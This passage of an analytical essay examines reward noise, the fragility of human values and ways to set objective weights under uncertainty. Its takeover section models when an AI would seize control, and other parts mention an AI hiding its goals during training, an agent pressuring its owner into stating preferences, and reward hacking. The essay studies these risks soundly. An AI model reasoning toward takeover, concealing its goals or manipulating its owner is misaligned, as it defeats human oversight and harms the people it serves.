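| 100 | 3.23 | 2.29 |

Independent errors in the scores used to train an AI system should do little damage, because they average out over many scores. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, and a fault reverses each score with probability p. A correct answer then earns 1 − p on average and a wrong one earns p. For any p below one half, this only rescales the true reward by 1 − 2p and adds a constant, so the best policy stays the same. Learning is slower, though, because the gap between right and wrong answers shrinks. At p = 0.5 the gap disappears and the agent can learn nothing from the scores. At p = 0.4 it is a fifth of its original size, so the agent needs about 25 times as many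 scores to detect it as reliably.

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed 40% of the rewards while training the language model Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% when all the rewards were right. They also got above 70% by rewarding phrases such as "first, I need to" without checking any answers, so the first result may be weaker support for rough objectives than it seems. The model may already have known most of the mathematics, in which case almost any reward could have taught it to use that knowledge.

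*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao and colleagues, strengthens that suspicion. They rewarded a related Qwen model at random, and its score on a standard set of mathematics problems still rose by about 21 percentage points. With correct rewards, it rose by about 29. Models from the Llama and OLMo families showed no comparable gains from random rewards. So a success with Qwen alone is weak evidence that training tolerates bad rewards in general.

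Aouad and colleagues measured how well reward models pick among existing answers, so their check doesn't depend on what a language model already knew. When they added noise that changed 33.6% of their 300,000 comparison labels, the peak gain still grew with the amount of data in nearly the same way, though the fit was a little looser. The noise was mild, mostly reversing choices between answers of similar quality. Their proof relies on the errors cancelling. If each answer is in many comparisons, the fraction it wins approaches the correct value even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

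The error from a wrong weight doesn't cancel in this way, because it favours the same things every time. Developers now set such weights when they train models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a second model uses to grade each answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues compared a weighted sum of the criteria with an overall grade from a judge that had read the whole rubric, and the overall grade did somewhat better. With rubrics written by a language model, they found that including the weights made minimal difference, but that rubrics cut down to the essential criteria did worse than fuller ones.

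## Do small errors in describing human values ruin the outcome?

An owner of gold and energy can describe what she wants with two numbers, but nobody has written down what humanity wants. Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that an AI with a slightly incomplete description of human values could make the future lose nearly all its value. He wrote that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. This seems to contradict the small losses calculated for wrong weights, but whether it does depends on which errors he meant.

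### One missing value

Yudkowsky's main example is boredom, the desire not to keep doing the same thing. A mind with almost every human value except this one might find the best experience and replay it forever. Another mind might know which feelings people enjoy, but not that the feelings should be about something real. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, so nobody would enjoy them, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure such a mind is possible. He thought more than one value was this important, but he didn't think all of them were.

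A superintelligence would judge endless repetition by its own utility function, and if that function doesn't penalize repetition, it would have no reason to avoid it. Intelligence doesn't require human boredom. An agent with a thousand turns on a row of slot machines might spend fifty turns finding the one that pays best, then play that machine for the other 950. People want new things even after they have found the best one, which Yudkowsky regards as an accident of evolution. Once an agent without this desire controls the future, nobody is left who could restore it.

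He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't imagine. He thinks such a future will exist only if somebody who values it works to create it. A world that is good for people takes matter and energy, and most other goals are best achieved by using them for something else.

A new calculation shows how much an agent could lose by misjudging boredom. In it, a mind has time for a million experiences and can choose from a million kinds. The values of the kinds are spread evenly from 0 to 100 the first time, and each repeat of a kind is worth half as much as the time before.

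| How much of its value the agent thinks a repeat keeps | Most times it repeats one kind | True total | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (correct) | 2 | 58.3 million | 0 |
| 90% | 5 | 48.0 million | 18% |
| 99% | 14 | 22.9 million | 61% |
| 100% (boredom omitted) | 1,000,000 | 200 | over 99.999% |

The second column includes the first time. Even an agent that thinks a repeat keeps 99% of its value gets more than a third of the best total, while one that leaves out boredom loses practically everything. The result in the last row also depends on how quickly repeats lose their value. If every repeat were worth 60% of the first time, the agent without boredom would lose only 12%.

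In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value. He added that people might even want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few. If so, a description of human values that included these three could get much else wrong without losing most of that value. But he has also made a broader claim, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in *An Even Deeper Atheism*. If someone starts with an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and begins to mutate it, Yudkowsky thinks the value that an AI creates from it "falls off rapidly". If he is right, slight errors of many kinds would be disastrous.

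### Would a learned description forget boredom?

As Carlsmith notes, the AI researcher Katja Grace pointed out that the standard examples involve a rather special kind of small error, because each leaves out a whole value. Someone describing a face from scratch might forget the nostrils, but a system trained on photographs of faces won't leave them out. It may get faces slightly wrong in many ways, yet most of the faces it generates look like faces. So a system that learned about human flourishing from many examples would be more likely to misjudge boredom than to omit it. Even a handwritten description might be quite close if a hundred people spent a century on it.

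The weakness of the analogy is that a face generator produces typical examples, whereas an optimiser looks for whatever scores highest. When researchers adjust an image to make a network's neurons fire as strongly as possible, they tend to get noise and meaningless fine patterns. The image a network rates as most face-like may therefore not look like a face.

Richer training data might help, because a system that could also touch and hear things and see the results of its own actions might learn concepts closer to human ones. But values are harder to check than faces, which anyone can check by looking. People disagree about many questions that a powerful AI might have to settle, such as whether it is good to create additional happy people, and more examples of human behaviour may not answer them.

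The analogy is therefore good evidence that a learned description would include boredom, but much weaker evidence that an agent could safely maximise that description. People disagree partly about which row of the table would describe an AI, and we can't tell that from the table.

### What counts as a small error?

*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a note from the research group Dovetail, gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of a utility function. This changes the function's description by about one bit, but an agent that maximises the new function will seek what its owner least wants.

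The owner of gold and energy can show how badly the length of an edit measures its effect. Her true score is g + 2e, and her agent can reach any amounts for which g² + e² = 100. Suppose that the amounts can now be negative, like debts. Each of these edits changes or adds one character:

| What the agent maximises | Owner's true score |
| --- | --- |
| g + 2e (correct) | 22.4 |
| g + 3e | 22.1 |
| g + 20e | 20.5 |
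| g − 2e | −13.4 |
| −(g + 2e) | −22.4 |

(The last row counts the minus sign as the edit and ignores the brackets.)

The note also says small changes usually have small effects, for example when a smooth, bowl-shaped loss function represents the values. Dovetail expects that a non-trivial fraction of the value descriptions that might end up in an AI would lead to catastrophe, and a non-trivial fraction to a good outcome. It hopes mathematics can clarify how large the danger is.

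Another way to measure an error is by how much it changes the scores. If the agent's score is within ε of the true one for every outcome it can reach, its regret is at most 2ε, as shown earlier, so value isn't fragile to errors that are small in this sense. The fragility argument must be about descriptions that are accurate for familiar outcomes but wrong for some that a powerful agent could reach. An AI might also see little difference between two outcomes that seem very different to people, such as a world of happy people and a world of convincing recordings of them.

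In the debate that followed Grace's reply, one participant proposed a toy model in which the loss curves more steeply in some directions than in others. Suppose the loss is ½(0.01a² + 100b²), where a is a change in the colour of the buildings and b is a change in the air. Moving one unit from zero in a adds 0.005 to the loss, and the same move in b adds 50. An error in the agent's values will do little harm if the laws of nature or some other constraint allow it to change only the colour, but if it can change the air, a move of the same size adds 10,000 times as much loss.

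The toy model takes the size of the move as given, though. Steep curvature also keeps an agent close to the peak if its own objective includes that curvature. The danger is greatest when the agent doesn't know that people care about the air, which is again an error of omission.

The answer also depends on the kind of agent. In the earlier example with rare but huge errors, the same score worked almost perfectly for an agent that picked from the top 1% of options but hardly worked at all for one that picked from the top billionth. Nobody can therefore answer "Is value fragile?" without specifying the errors, the agent and the world in which it acts. Which kinds of agent people will build is a separate question.

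### Fragility and AI takeover

The fragility argument is mainly about what an AI would do if it controlled the world. Whether it would try to take control is a separate question, and fragility isn't always needed to explain why it might.

Suppose an AI would almost certainly succeed if it tried to take over, has so many ways to do so that it can find one it doesn't mind using, and cares about results far enough ahead for power to be useful. Even if humans would give it 99% of what it wants, it can gain the last 1% by taking over. An AI with excellent values could reason in the same way, unless it objected to seizing power itself. This argument doesn't assume that human values are fragile, though fragility is a reason to expect people to dislike the result.

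When a takeover might fail, the AI has more to weigh. Let T be the value it places on being in control, F the value of trying and failing, and B the value of the best peaceful alternative. If its chance of success is p, it has a reason to try when

pT + (1 − p)F > B

Setting T at 1 gives these figures:

| Value of the peaceful alternative to the AI | Chance of success needed if failure is worth 0 | Chance needed if failure is worth −1 |
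| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 50.5% |

Here fragility makes a takeover more likely, because small differences in values can also ruin the future by the AI's standards. If human values differ slightly from the AI's, and humans will optimise the future as hard as they can, the AI may regard a human future as nearly worthless. It is then in the bottom row and has a reason to attempt a takeover even if it is unlikely to succeed.

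People could move the AI up the table by credibly promising it a share of the future. This works best for an AI that gets most of what it wants from modest resources. If 1% of the world's resources would satisfy 90% of its wishes, giving it that share raises B to at least 0.9. An AI whose utility is proportional to its resources would get only 0.01 from the same share. The AI may also dislike lying or violence, or care mostly about finishing its current task, and either would make a takeover less attractive.

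### Human values compared with one another

Carlsmith's general argument for fragility is roughly that two slightly different utility functions may agree closely about outcomes in a limited range, but disagree in the much larger range that a powerful optimiser searches. One should then expect the outcome that scores highest on the wrong function to be no better than a random outcome, because its score is no evidence of its true value. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, since it leaves unexplained when and why the agreement breaks down. The results on heavy-tailed errors describe some cases in which it does, and others in which the true value keeps rising.

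The argument also applies to people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future of blissful experiences that never vary or have no contact with reality. On Yudkowsky's account, these ideals would destroy almost all value, so the friends would be as dangerous as an AI that fills the universe with paperclips, the usual example of a worthless goal. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering, often think alike and belong to the same social circles. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

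Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a route through the city and then end up far apart. Under almost every system, giving to charity is right and stealing from the poor is wrong. But at the extremes, the best outcome under one system is a universe filled with rats on heroin, and under another it is singing hymns forever in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

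Carlsmith says the idea that people would agree more if they thought for long enough is a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Without it, someone who thinks value is extremely fragile could end up trusting no one else with the future, not even a later version of herself whose values had changed after reading a book. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks many people would create a future far better than paperclips, and that the human case might show where claims of fragility are too hasty.

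That seems right up to a point. Anyone who would be content to live in a world shaped by a decent stranger's ideals already believes that some differences in values are tolerable. But they can still think that an AI's values would differ from their own far more than the stranger's do.

The harm from a difference in values can also be lopsided. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible will fully satisfy an agent that wants at least one, but will get almost nothing if that other agent is in control. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering has little reason to fear a universe of paperclips, because it would contain no suffering.

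### When shortfalls multiply

Even if no value is left out, small shortfalls in several values could combine into a large loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, suggest that the value of the future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If so, a future of happy, free clones would fall far short, as would one with a diverse population of happy drones engineered for work.

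In their toy model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03 and a future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034. Even a future at the 99.9th percentile reaches only about 0.48. That is a pessimistic way to draw the factors, but the product can also be low when every factor is high:

| Level of every factor | 10 factors | 50 factors | 100 factors |
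| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |

If the same factors were averaged instead of multiplied, a future that scored 90% on each would be worth 90%, however many factors there were. If one of ten such factors fell to zero, the average would fall by 10%, while the product would fall to zero.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define percentages of value, such as this 35%, through gambles. A future is worth half as much as the best one if a guarantee of it is as good as a coin toss between the best future and human extinction. So someone who accepts the ten-factor product should give up a guaranteed world that scores 90% on every factor for a 36% chance of a perfect world and a 64% chance of extinction. Many people would refuse. They could instead take the tenth root of the product, which makes the guaranteed world worth 90%. Both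 formulas rank outcomes in the same order, so they disagree only about gambles. Either formula gives a value of zero if any factor is zero.

Slightly wrong weights also do less harm in this model than one might infer from the table. Suppose the future is the product of ten equally important factors, each factor grows in proportion to the resources spent on it, and an agent gives them weights that are typically 10% off. It spends too much on some and too little on others, so the errors partly offset each other. By the earlier formula, the product falls by about 5%, which 0.5% more resources would make up. The product falls to 35% of its full value only if all ten factors are 10% short at once, which is more likely if the agent has misunderstood what each one is.

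Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures achieves at least half the value of the best one humanity could realistically reach. If value is proportional to the resources put to good use, an ideal society that fills only the Milky Way achieves one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Views that put an upper limit on value can be fussy too. If they count good and bad things separately, a tiny proportion of bad things in a vast civilisation can cancel half the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill find only a narrow class of views that is easier to satisfy, and they think those views have serious problems.

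Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, because it implies gambling away futures that would be wonderful in absolute terms. It also differs from Yudkowsky's conclusion. He was warning of a future with almost nothing worth having, while a flourishing Milky Way that misses nearly all the attainable value would still contain billions of good lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that a narrow target isn't necessarily unlikely to be hit, because people might come to agree on where it is and aim for it.

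### Whether anyone can correct the error

Everything so far assumes that the AI's values stay fixed. If people can keep adjusting its values and its role, the outcome depends on whether they correct errors faster than its influence grows.

Suppose an AI's influence doubles every year, from 1% of important decisions to 64% after six years, and the harm is proportional to its influence times the error in its values. If people halve the error every two years, the yearly harm after six years is eight times as large as at the start. If they halve it every six months, the yearly harm falls to a sixty-fourth of its starting level. In that case, by the time the AI makes most decisions, its values might be good enough to produce a wonderful future, though perhaps not the best one.

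Societies already cope with companies, politicians and individuals whose goals differ from the public's. Law and social pressure restrain most of them, and people revise laws that fail. But this works partly because no government or company is strong enough to ignore everyone else, and an AI more powerful than most other agents combined might be strong enough. An AI might also hide its real goals to get through training. Training would then no longer pull those goals towards human values, so the error could be very large, and people would have no reason to correct it if they didn't notice it.

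## How should weights be set when nobody knows the right ones?

Every loss calculated so far compares the agent's choice with the best choice under the owner's true weights. That assumes she has true weights, even if nobody knows them. For many people, this assumption is probably false.

### Do exact weights exist?

In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) gives the example of someone looking for a flat. One flat is small and close to nature, with a medium commute. Another building is far from nature but close to work, and has flats of every size, the largest of which is clearly better than the small flat. A person with exact weights could name the size at which a flat in that building becomes the better choice. Thoma argues that a person's desires often don't determine that size.

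We can't solve this by calling the person indifferent. If she were indifferent between two flats, one extra square metre in either would make her prefer that flat, but when her desires leave the choice open, the extra square metre doesn't settle it.

Utilities can also be imprecise because a person lacks experience. In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, Weirich describes a graduate who is deciding whether to enter medical school and can't say exactly how attractive life as a physician would be. Thinking about it longer may not help, because reflection can't replace experience. Although her attitude is definite, no single number describes it accurately, but an interval might.

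The fallacy in Thoma's title concerns economists who try to measure how well off each person is by that person's own standards. People make inconsistent choices, so these economists work out what each person would choose if she were consistent, and treat that as her true interest. Thoma grants that people ought to have exact, consistent preferences. But there may be several permissible ways for a person to become consistent, and until she adopts one, nobody can say which set of consistent preferences measures her welfare.

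The best-known example is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer €250 million for certain to a lottery that pays €1.25 billion with a probability of 10%, €250 million with a probability of 89%, and nothing with a probability of 1%. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of €1.25 billion to an 11% chance of €250 million. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference requires U(€250 million)/U(€1.25 billion) to be above 10/11 (about 0.909) and the second requires it to be below 10/11, so no utility function allows both. A person could become consistent by changing either preference, and Thoma suspects that there is often no fact about the person that favours one change over the other.

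Someone who fits exact weights to an owner's choices therefore risks basing some of those weights on his own assumptions. Thoma finds signs of this in economics. Advocates of nudging tend to assume that shoppers really prefer the healthier snack, and some methods for correcting people's choices between gambles produce preferences that are neutral about risk. An AI developer could also build in his own assumptions without noticing.

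### What every admissible weighting agrees on

The alternative is to keep the whole set of weightings that fit what the owner wants. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that much of utility theory holds without assuming that a person can compare every pair of options. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a set of utility functions can exactly represent the preferences among gambles of someone who can't compare every pair. That person finds one gamble at least as good as another if every function in the set scores it at least as high. If the functions disagree about which is better, the person's preferences don't rank the two.

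A hypothetical renter scores four homes from 0 to 10 on size and ease of commute. The weight on size could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, and the commute gets the rest.

| Home | Size | Commute | Score if size has weight 0.3 | Score if size has weight 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Studio | 2 | 10 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| Two-room flat | 7 | 6 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| Suburban house | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Farmhouse | 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

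No home beats another on both size and commute, so she couldn't reject any of them without weights. With the range of weights, she can reject the suburban house and the farmhouse, because the two-room flat scores higher than both at each end of the range. It also scores higher at every weight in between, since each score changes in a straight line as the weight changes. The suburban house scores higher than the farmhouse throughout the range. Whether the studio scores higher than each of the other three depends on the weight.

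Letting an agent do as it likes whenever the weightings disagree can leave its user worse off. Suppose the renter has the two-room flat. Her agent may swap it for the studio, since some admissible weightings favour the studio. Later it may swap the studio for the farmhouse, which other admissible weightings favour. But every weighting ranks the farmhouse below the flat she started with. An agent that picks any weight in the range and keeps to it can't make this mistake. This is the usual argument for exact preferences, and it applies even if the exact number is arbitrary.

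### Testing how far a weight must move

The renter may not need to pick an exact weight for size, because her best choice changes only at 0.444. The studio is best below that weight, and the two-room flat is best above it. She can instead ask whether she would give up four points of commute for five points of size.

Decision analysts use sensitivity analysis to test how far a weight can change before the best choice changes. It takes little work, and it often shows that people can stop arguing about a weight. For example, someone's best guess for a weight might be 0.55, and it might have to fall by about a fifth before she chose differently. The test doesn't measure how likely such a fall is, and it can mislead when someone changes only one weight at a time. Suppose every weight is 1, and an agent chooses 10 units each of gold and energy, worth 20 in total, over 17 units of land. Cutting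 the weight on either gold or energy by 20% lowers that total to 18, which still beats the land. Cutting both weights by 20% lowers it to 16, which makes the land the better choice.

### Minimising the largest loss

If the weight could lie on either side of the point where the choice changes, the agent can use minimax regret to limit its worst possible regret. It finds each option's largest regret across the possible weightings, then picks the option for which this number is smallest.

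Suppose an owner has a budget to spend on gold and energy, which both cost $1 a unit and are perfect substitutes. Gold's weight is between 0.3 and 0.6, and the two weights sum to 1. She wants only energy if gold's weight is below 0.5 and only gold if it is above 0.5. Losses are budget-equivalent.

| Share spent on gold | Loss if gold's weight is 0.3 | Loss if gold's weight is 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
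| 0% | 0 | 33% |
| 37% | 21% | 21% |
| 50% | 29% | 17% |
| 100% | 57% | 0 |

The largest loss always occurs at one end of the range. Buying more gold increases the loss at 0.3 and reduces it at 0.6, so the best compromise is where the two are equal. If x is the share spent on gold, this means

0.4x/0.7 = 0.2(1 − x)/0.6

which gives x = 0.37 and a loss of at most 21%.

The owner loses much less from the uncertainty if they want some of both goods. With logarithmic utility and the same range of weights, the agent should spend 45% on gold, and the owner can't lose more than 4.5%.

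The answer also depends on how one measures regret. If the agent minimises the raw difference in scores instead of the budget-equivalent loss, it spends 33% on gold. If it first rescales each weighting so that energy always has a weight of 1, it spends 47%. Rescaling doesn't change which allocation is best under each weighting, but it changes how their regrets compare. It has no effect on budget-equivalent loss.

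Another weakness of minimax regret is that the extreme weightings determine the answer, however implausible they are. Adding a far-fetched weight of 0.1 to the range would reduce spending on gold from 37% to 27%.

Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier applied minimax regret to agents that plan over many steps with an uncertain reward. They also used it to decide which questions to ask the user, since the answer to a good question reduces the largest remaining regret. In the gold and energy example, asking whether gold's weight is above 0.45 would reduce the largest loss from 21% to zero if the answer is no, and to 12% if it is yes. Asking whether it is above 0.5 would reduce the loss to zero whatever the answer.

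### When the agent can't learn anything

An agent that can never learn the true reward may be unable to guarantee losing less than half the value at stake. Turner's proof of this applies if the set of possible rewards includes a reward R and another of the form b − mR, where m is positive and b is any number, so the second reward need not be the exact reverse of the first.

The gold and energy example meets this condition. If gold's weight is 0.3, each dollar of the budget brings a value of 0.7 − 0.4x. If the weight is 0.6, it brings 0.4 + 0.2x, which equals 0.75 minus half of the first value. So a seemingly moderate uncertainty, from 0.3 to 0.6, is enough for the theorem to apply.

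Losing half the value here means losing half the gap between the best and worst outcomes, which is less severe than it sounds. An agent that spends half the budget on each good loses half of that gap at both ends of the range of weights, 0.3 and 0.6. At a weight of 0.3, it gets 0.5 units of value per dollar, when the best possible is 0.7 and the worst is 0.3. This is equivalent to losing 29% of the budget. At a weight of 0.6, the equivalent loss is 17%.

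Turner's other condition is that the agent's choices matter, meaning that the best outcome differs from the worst. Both conditions hold if each state of the world could have any reward between two limits and the agent has a real choice. Assigning probabilities to the rewards doesn't help if those probabilities are completely unknown. Turner shows that the worst expected loss is then as large as the worst loss.

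A little knowledge of the weights can make the theorem inapplicable. If gold's weight is between 0.3 and 0.45, energy is always the better purchase, so the agent loses nothing by buying it. With more than two goods at the same price, knowing the order of the weights is enough, because reversing a reward also reverses that order.

### Averaging over many utility functions

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, proposed giving an agent many possible utility functions instead of one. According to LessWrong's *value learning*, which quotes the proposal, each function in the pool has a probability that depends on what the agent has observed and done, and the agent calculates an expected value over the whole pool. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone who may be at home or at work. When the drone learns where the person is, it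 updates its utility function to favor going there.

For weighted sums, this amounts to using the average weights. If gold's weight is equally likely to be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, the average is 0.45, so the agent spends the whole budget on energy. This gives the owner the highest expected score, about 7% more than the minimax plan, but she loses 33% if the weight turns out to be 0.6. With logarithmic utility, the agent would spend 45% on gold, almost exactly the same share as under minimax regret.

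An agent that averages can also change its behavior drastically after a small change in its beliefs. If its average weight on gold moved from 0.49 to 0.51, it would sell all its energy and buy gold. The two purchases are nearly equally good at that point, but an agent whose average kept moving back and forth between these values would waste money on trading and never finish anything that takes sustained effort.

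Averaging also requires a common scale. Suppose the pool contains two equally likely functions, which put weights of 0.3 and 0.6 on gold and the rest on energy. Their average favours energy, at 0.55 to 0.45. Multiplying every number in the second function by three changes neither the preferences it describes nor its probability, but the average now favours gold, at 1.05 to 0.95. The designers could not learn which scale is right by observing the owner's choices.

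A more serious objection is that the agent may interfere with what it learns. *Value learners & wireheading* describes the agent as judging each possible future by the beliefs about utility that it would hold in that future. Suppose the agent can supply 10 units of gold or 100 units of energy, and thinks its owner is equally likely to want gold or energy. It expects a score of 55 if it asks her and supplies what she asks for, but 100 if it can pressure her into saying "energy" and will believe her afterwards.

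Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, established when this is a problem and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it entirely. The agent's score is adjusted so that it neither gains nor loses when its values change. In the example, the agent would also avoid the problem if it recognised that an answer it has forced out of her is no evidence of what she wants. It would then still think there was a 50% chance that she wanted gold, so supplying energy would have an expected score of 50, and asking her honestly would be better. It is difficult to make sure that an agent which learns from people reasons this way.

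### Treating the stated weights as evidence

Designers usually choose weights while thinking of particular situations. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and four colleagues used this fact in a method they called inverse reward design. The agent doesn't take the stated weights literally, but treats them as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. It assumes that

probability of stating weights v, if the true weights are w ∝ exp(β × true score of the behaviour that v produces in those situations)

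where β represents how good the designer is at choosing weights. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work out which true weights are likely.

In their main example, a designer expects a robot to cross grass and dirt, and sets suitable weights for both. The robot then meets lava, which she never considered. There was no lava where she tested the robot, so she would have chosen the same weights whatever the true weight on lava was. The robot therefore infers nothing about lava from its omission, whereas an ordinary optimiser would treat the missing weight as zero.

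The robot must also be cautious about what it doesn't know. Suppose that crossing the lava saves 1 unit of effort, and the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. An agent that averages over these weights would cross, because the crossing is worth 1 on average. An agent that plans for the worst case would go round, because crossing could lose it 9.

This is one of the few methods that can help with an omission, but it works only if the robot can tell lava from grass. The robot would also be as wary of a new bridge as of lava, so it may refuse many good options. The method takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to consider how other weights would have performed if the designer had stated them. It also assumes that the stated weights work well in the situations she considered, which won't be true if she misjudged those as well.

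### Stopping short of the best score

Other methods limit how hard the agent optimises, on the assumption that the weights are wrong in unknown ways. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed one such agent, the quantilizer. It starts with a trusted source of plans, such as the things a careful person might do. It then ranks the plans by score and draws one at random from, say, the top 1%, instead of taking the highest-scoring one.

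The best feature of this method is that it limits expected harm whatever the error in the score. Choosing from the top 1% makes each plan at most 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted source, so expected harm of any kind is at most 100 times as large. If one trusted plan in a million would do a billion dollars of damage, the expected damage is $1,000 under the trusted source and at most $100,000 under the quantilizer, whereas an ordinary optimiser might choose the disastrous plan every time.

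The guarantee offers little protection if the trusted source is dangerous, and the method can't find a good plan that the source would never produce. The guarantee also weakens when the agent makes many decisions. An agent that picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of ten actions up to 10 billion times as likely as it would be under the trusted source. Choosing one complete plan from the top 10% would avoid this, but the agent would have to plan all ten steps in advance.

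Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan (2025) studied a related method, which penalises an agent for moving away from a trusted policy. They start with the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward in the situations that the trusted policy produces. If we measure gains over that policy in standard deviations, their guarantee is

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

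Here χ² measures how much the agent's behaviour has changed. It is the average, over the trusted policy's behaviour, of (new frequency / old frequency − 1)² for each action in each situation.

The formula also applies to a quantilizer, an agent that picks from the top fraction q of trusted options, because its χ² is 1/q − 1. The figures below are a new calculation that assumes normally distributed proxy scores. The last column gives the true gain if the errors are also normal and are independent of quality.

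| Correlation | Options selected | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain with normal errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | Top half | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | Top 1% | 2.67 | None | 2.40 |
| 0.99 | Top half | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.27 | 2.64 |

The guarantee is pessimistic because it allows for the worst errors consistent with the correlation. Neth warns that correlations are fragile and may vanish when an agent optimises. The formula gives an upper bound on how fast that can happen.

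The usual penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence can miss a rare but enormous change, as with the model that gave an absurdly overrated answer one time in a million. That model's χ² would be about a million, so a penalty on χ² would stop it. Laidlaw and his co-authors tested the χ² penalty on several tasks, including the traffic, Covid and insulin simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, and reported that it generally prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty. Like a quantilizer, though, the method needs a trusted policy that is already fairly good, and a strong penalty blocks real improvements too.

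### Minimum amounts

An owner who can't give exact weights may still know that she needs at least some of everything on her list. She can tell the agent to buy a minimum amount of each item and spend the rest of the budget according to its weights.

In the logarithmic portfolio of gold, energy, land and water, an agent that underweighted water a hundredfold lost the owner 31% of her budget. If she requires at least 5 units of each resource, she loses only 2.0% with the same wrong weights. If water's correct weight were 0.01, she would want only 1 unit of it, and having to buy 5 would lose her 2.4%. The minimum therefore protects her from a large loss here at the risk of a small one. The same minimum would be impossible with fifty items, because 5% of the budget for each would exceed the whole budget.

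Minimum amounts don't protect an item that nobody listed. Suppose the agent can turn the owner's health into resources, for example by making her work in a dangerous mine. After it has bought 5 units of every listed item, it can still raise its score by sacrificing more of her health. The proof that missing items fall to their floors still holds, because it requires only one listed item that the agent can still increase.

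Minimums are easier to set than weights, because she could add one for health without knowing what weight health deserves. But she would have to think of including health, and somebody would have to measure it. Using several objectives has the same limitation. Neth notes that an agent that has to do well on a set of proxies can still neglect something that none of them measures.
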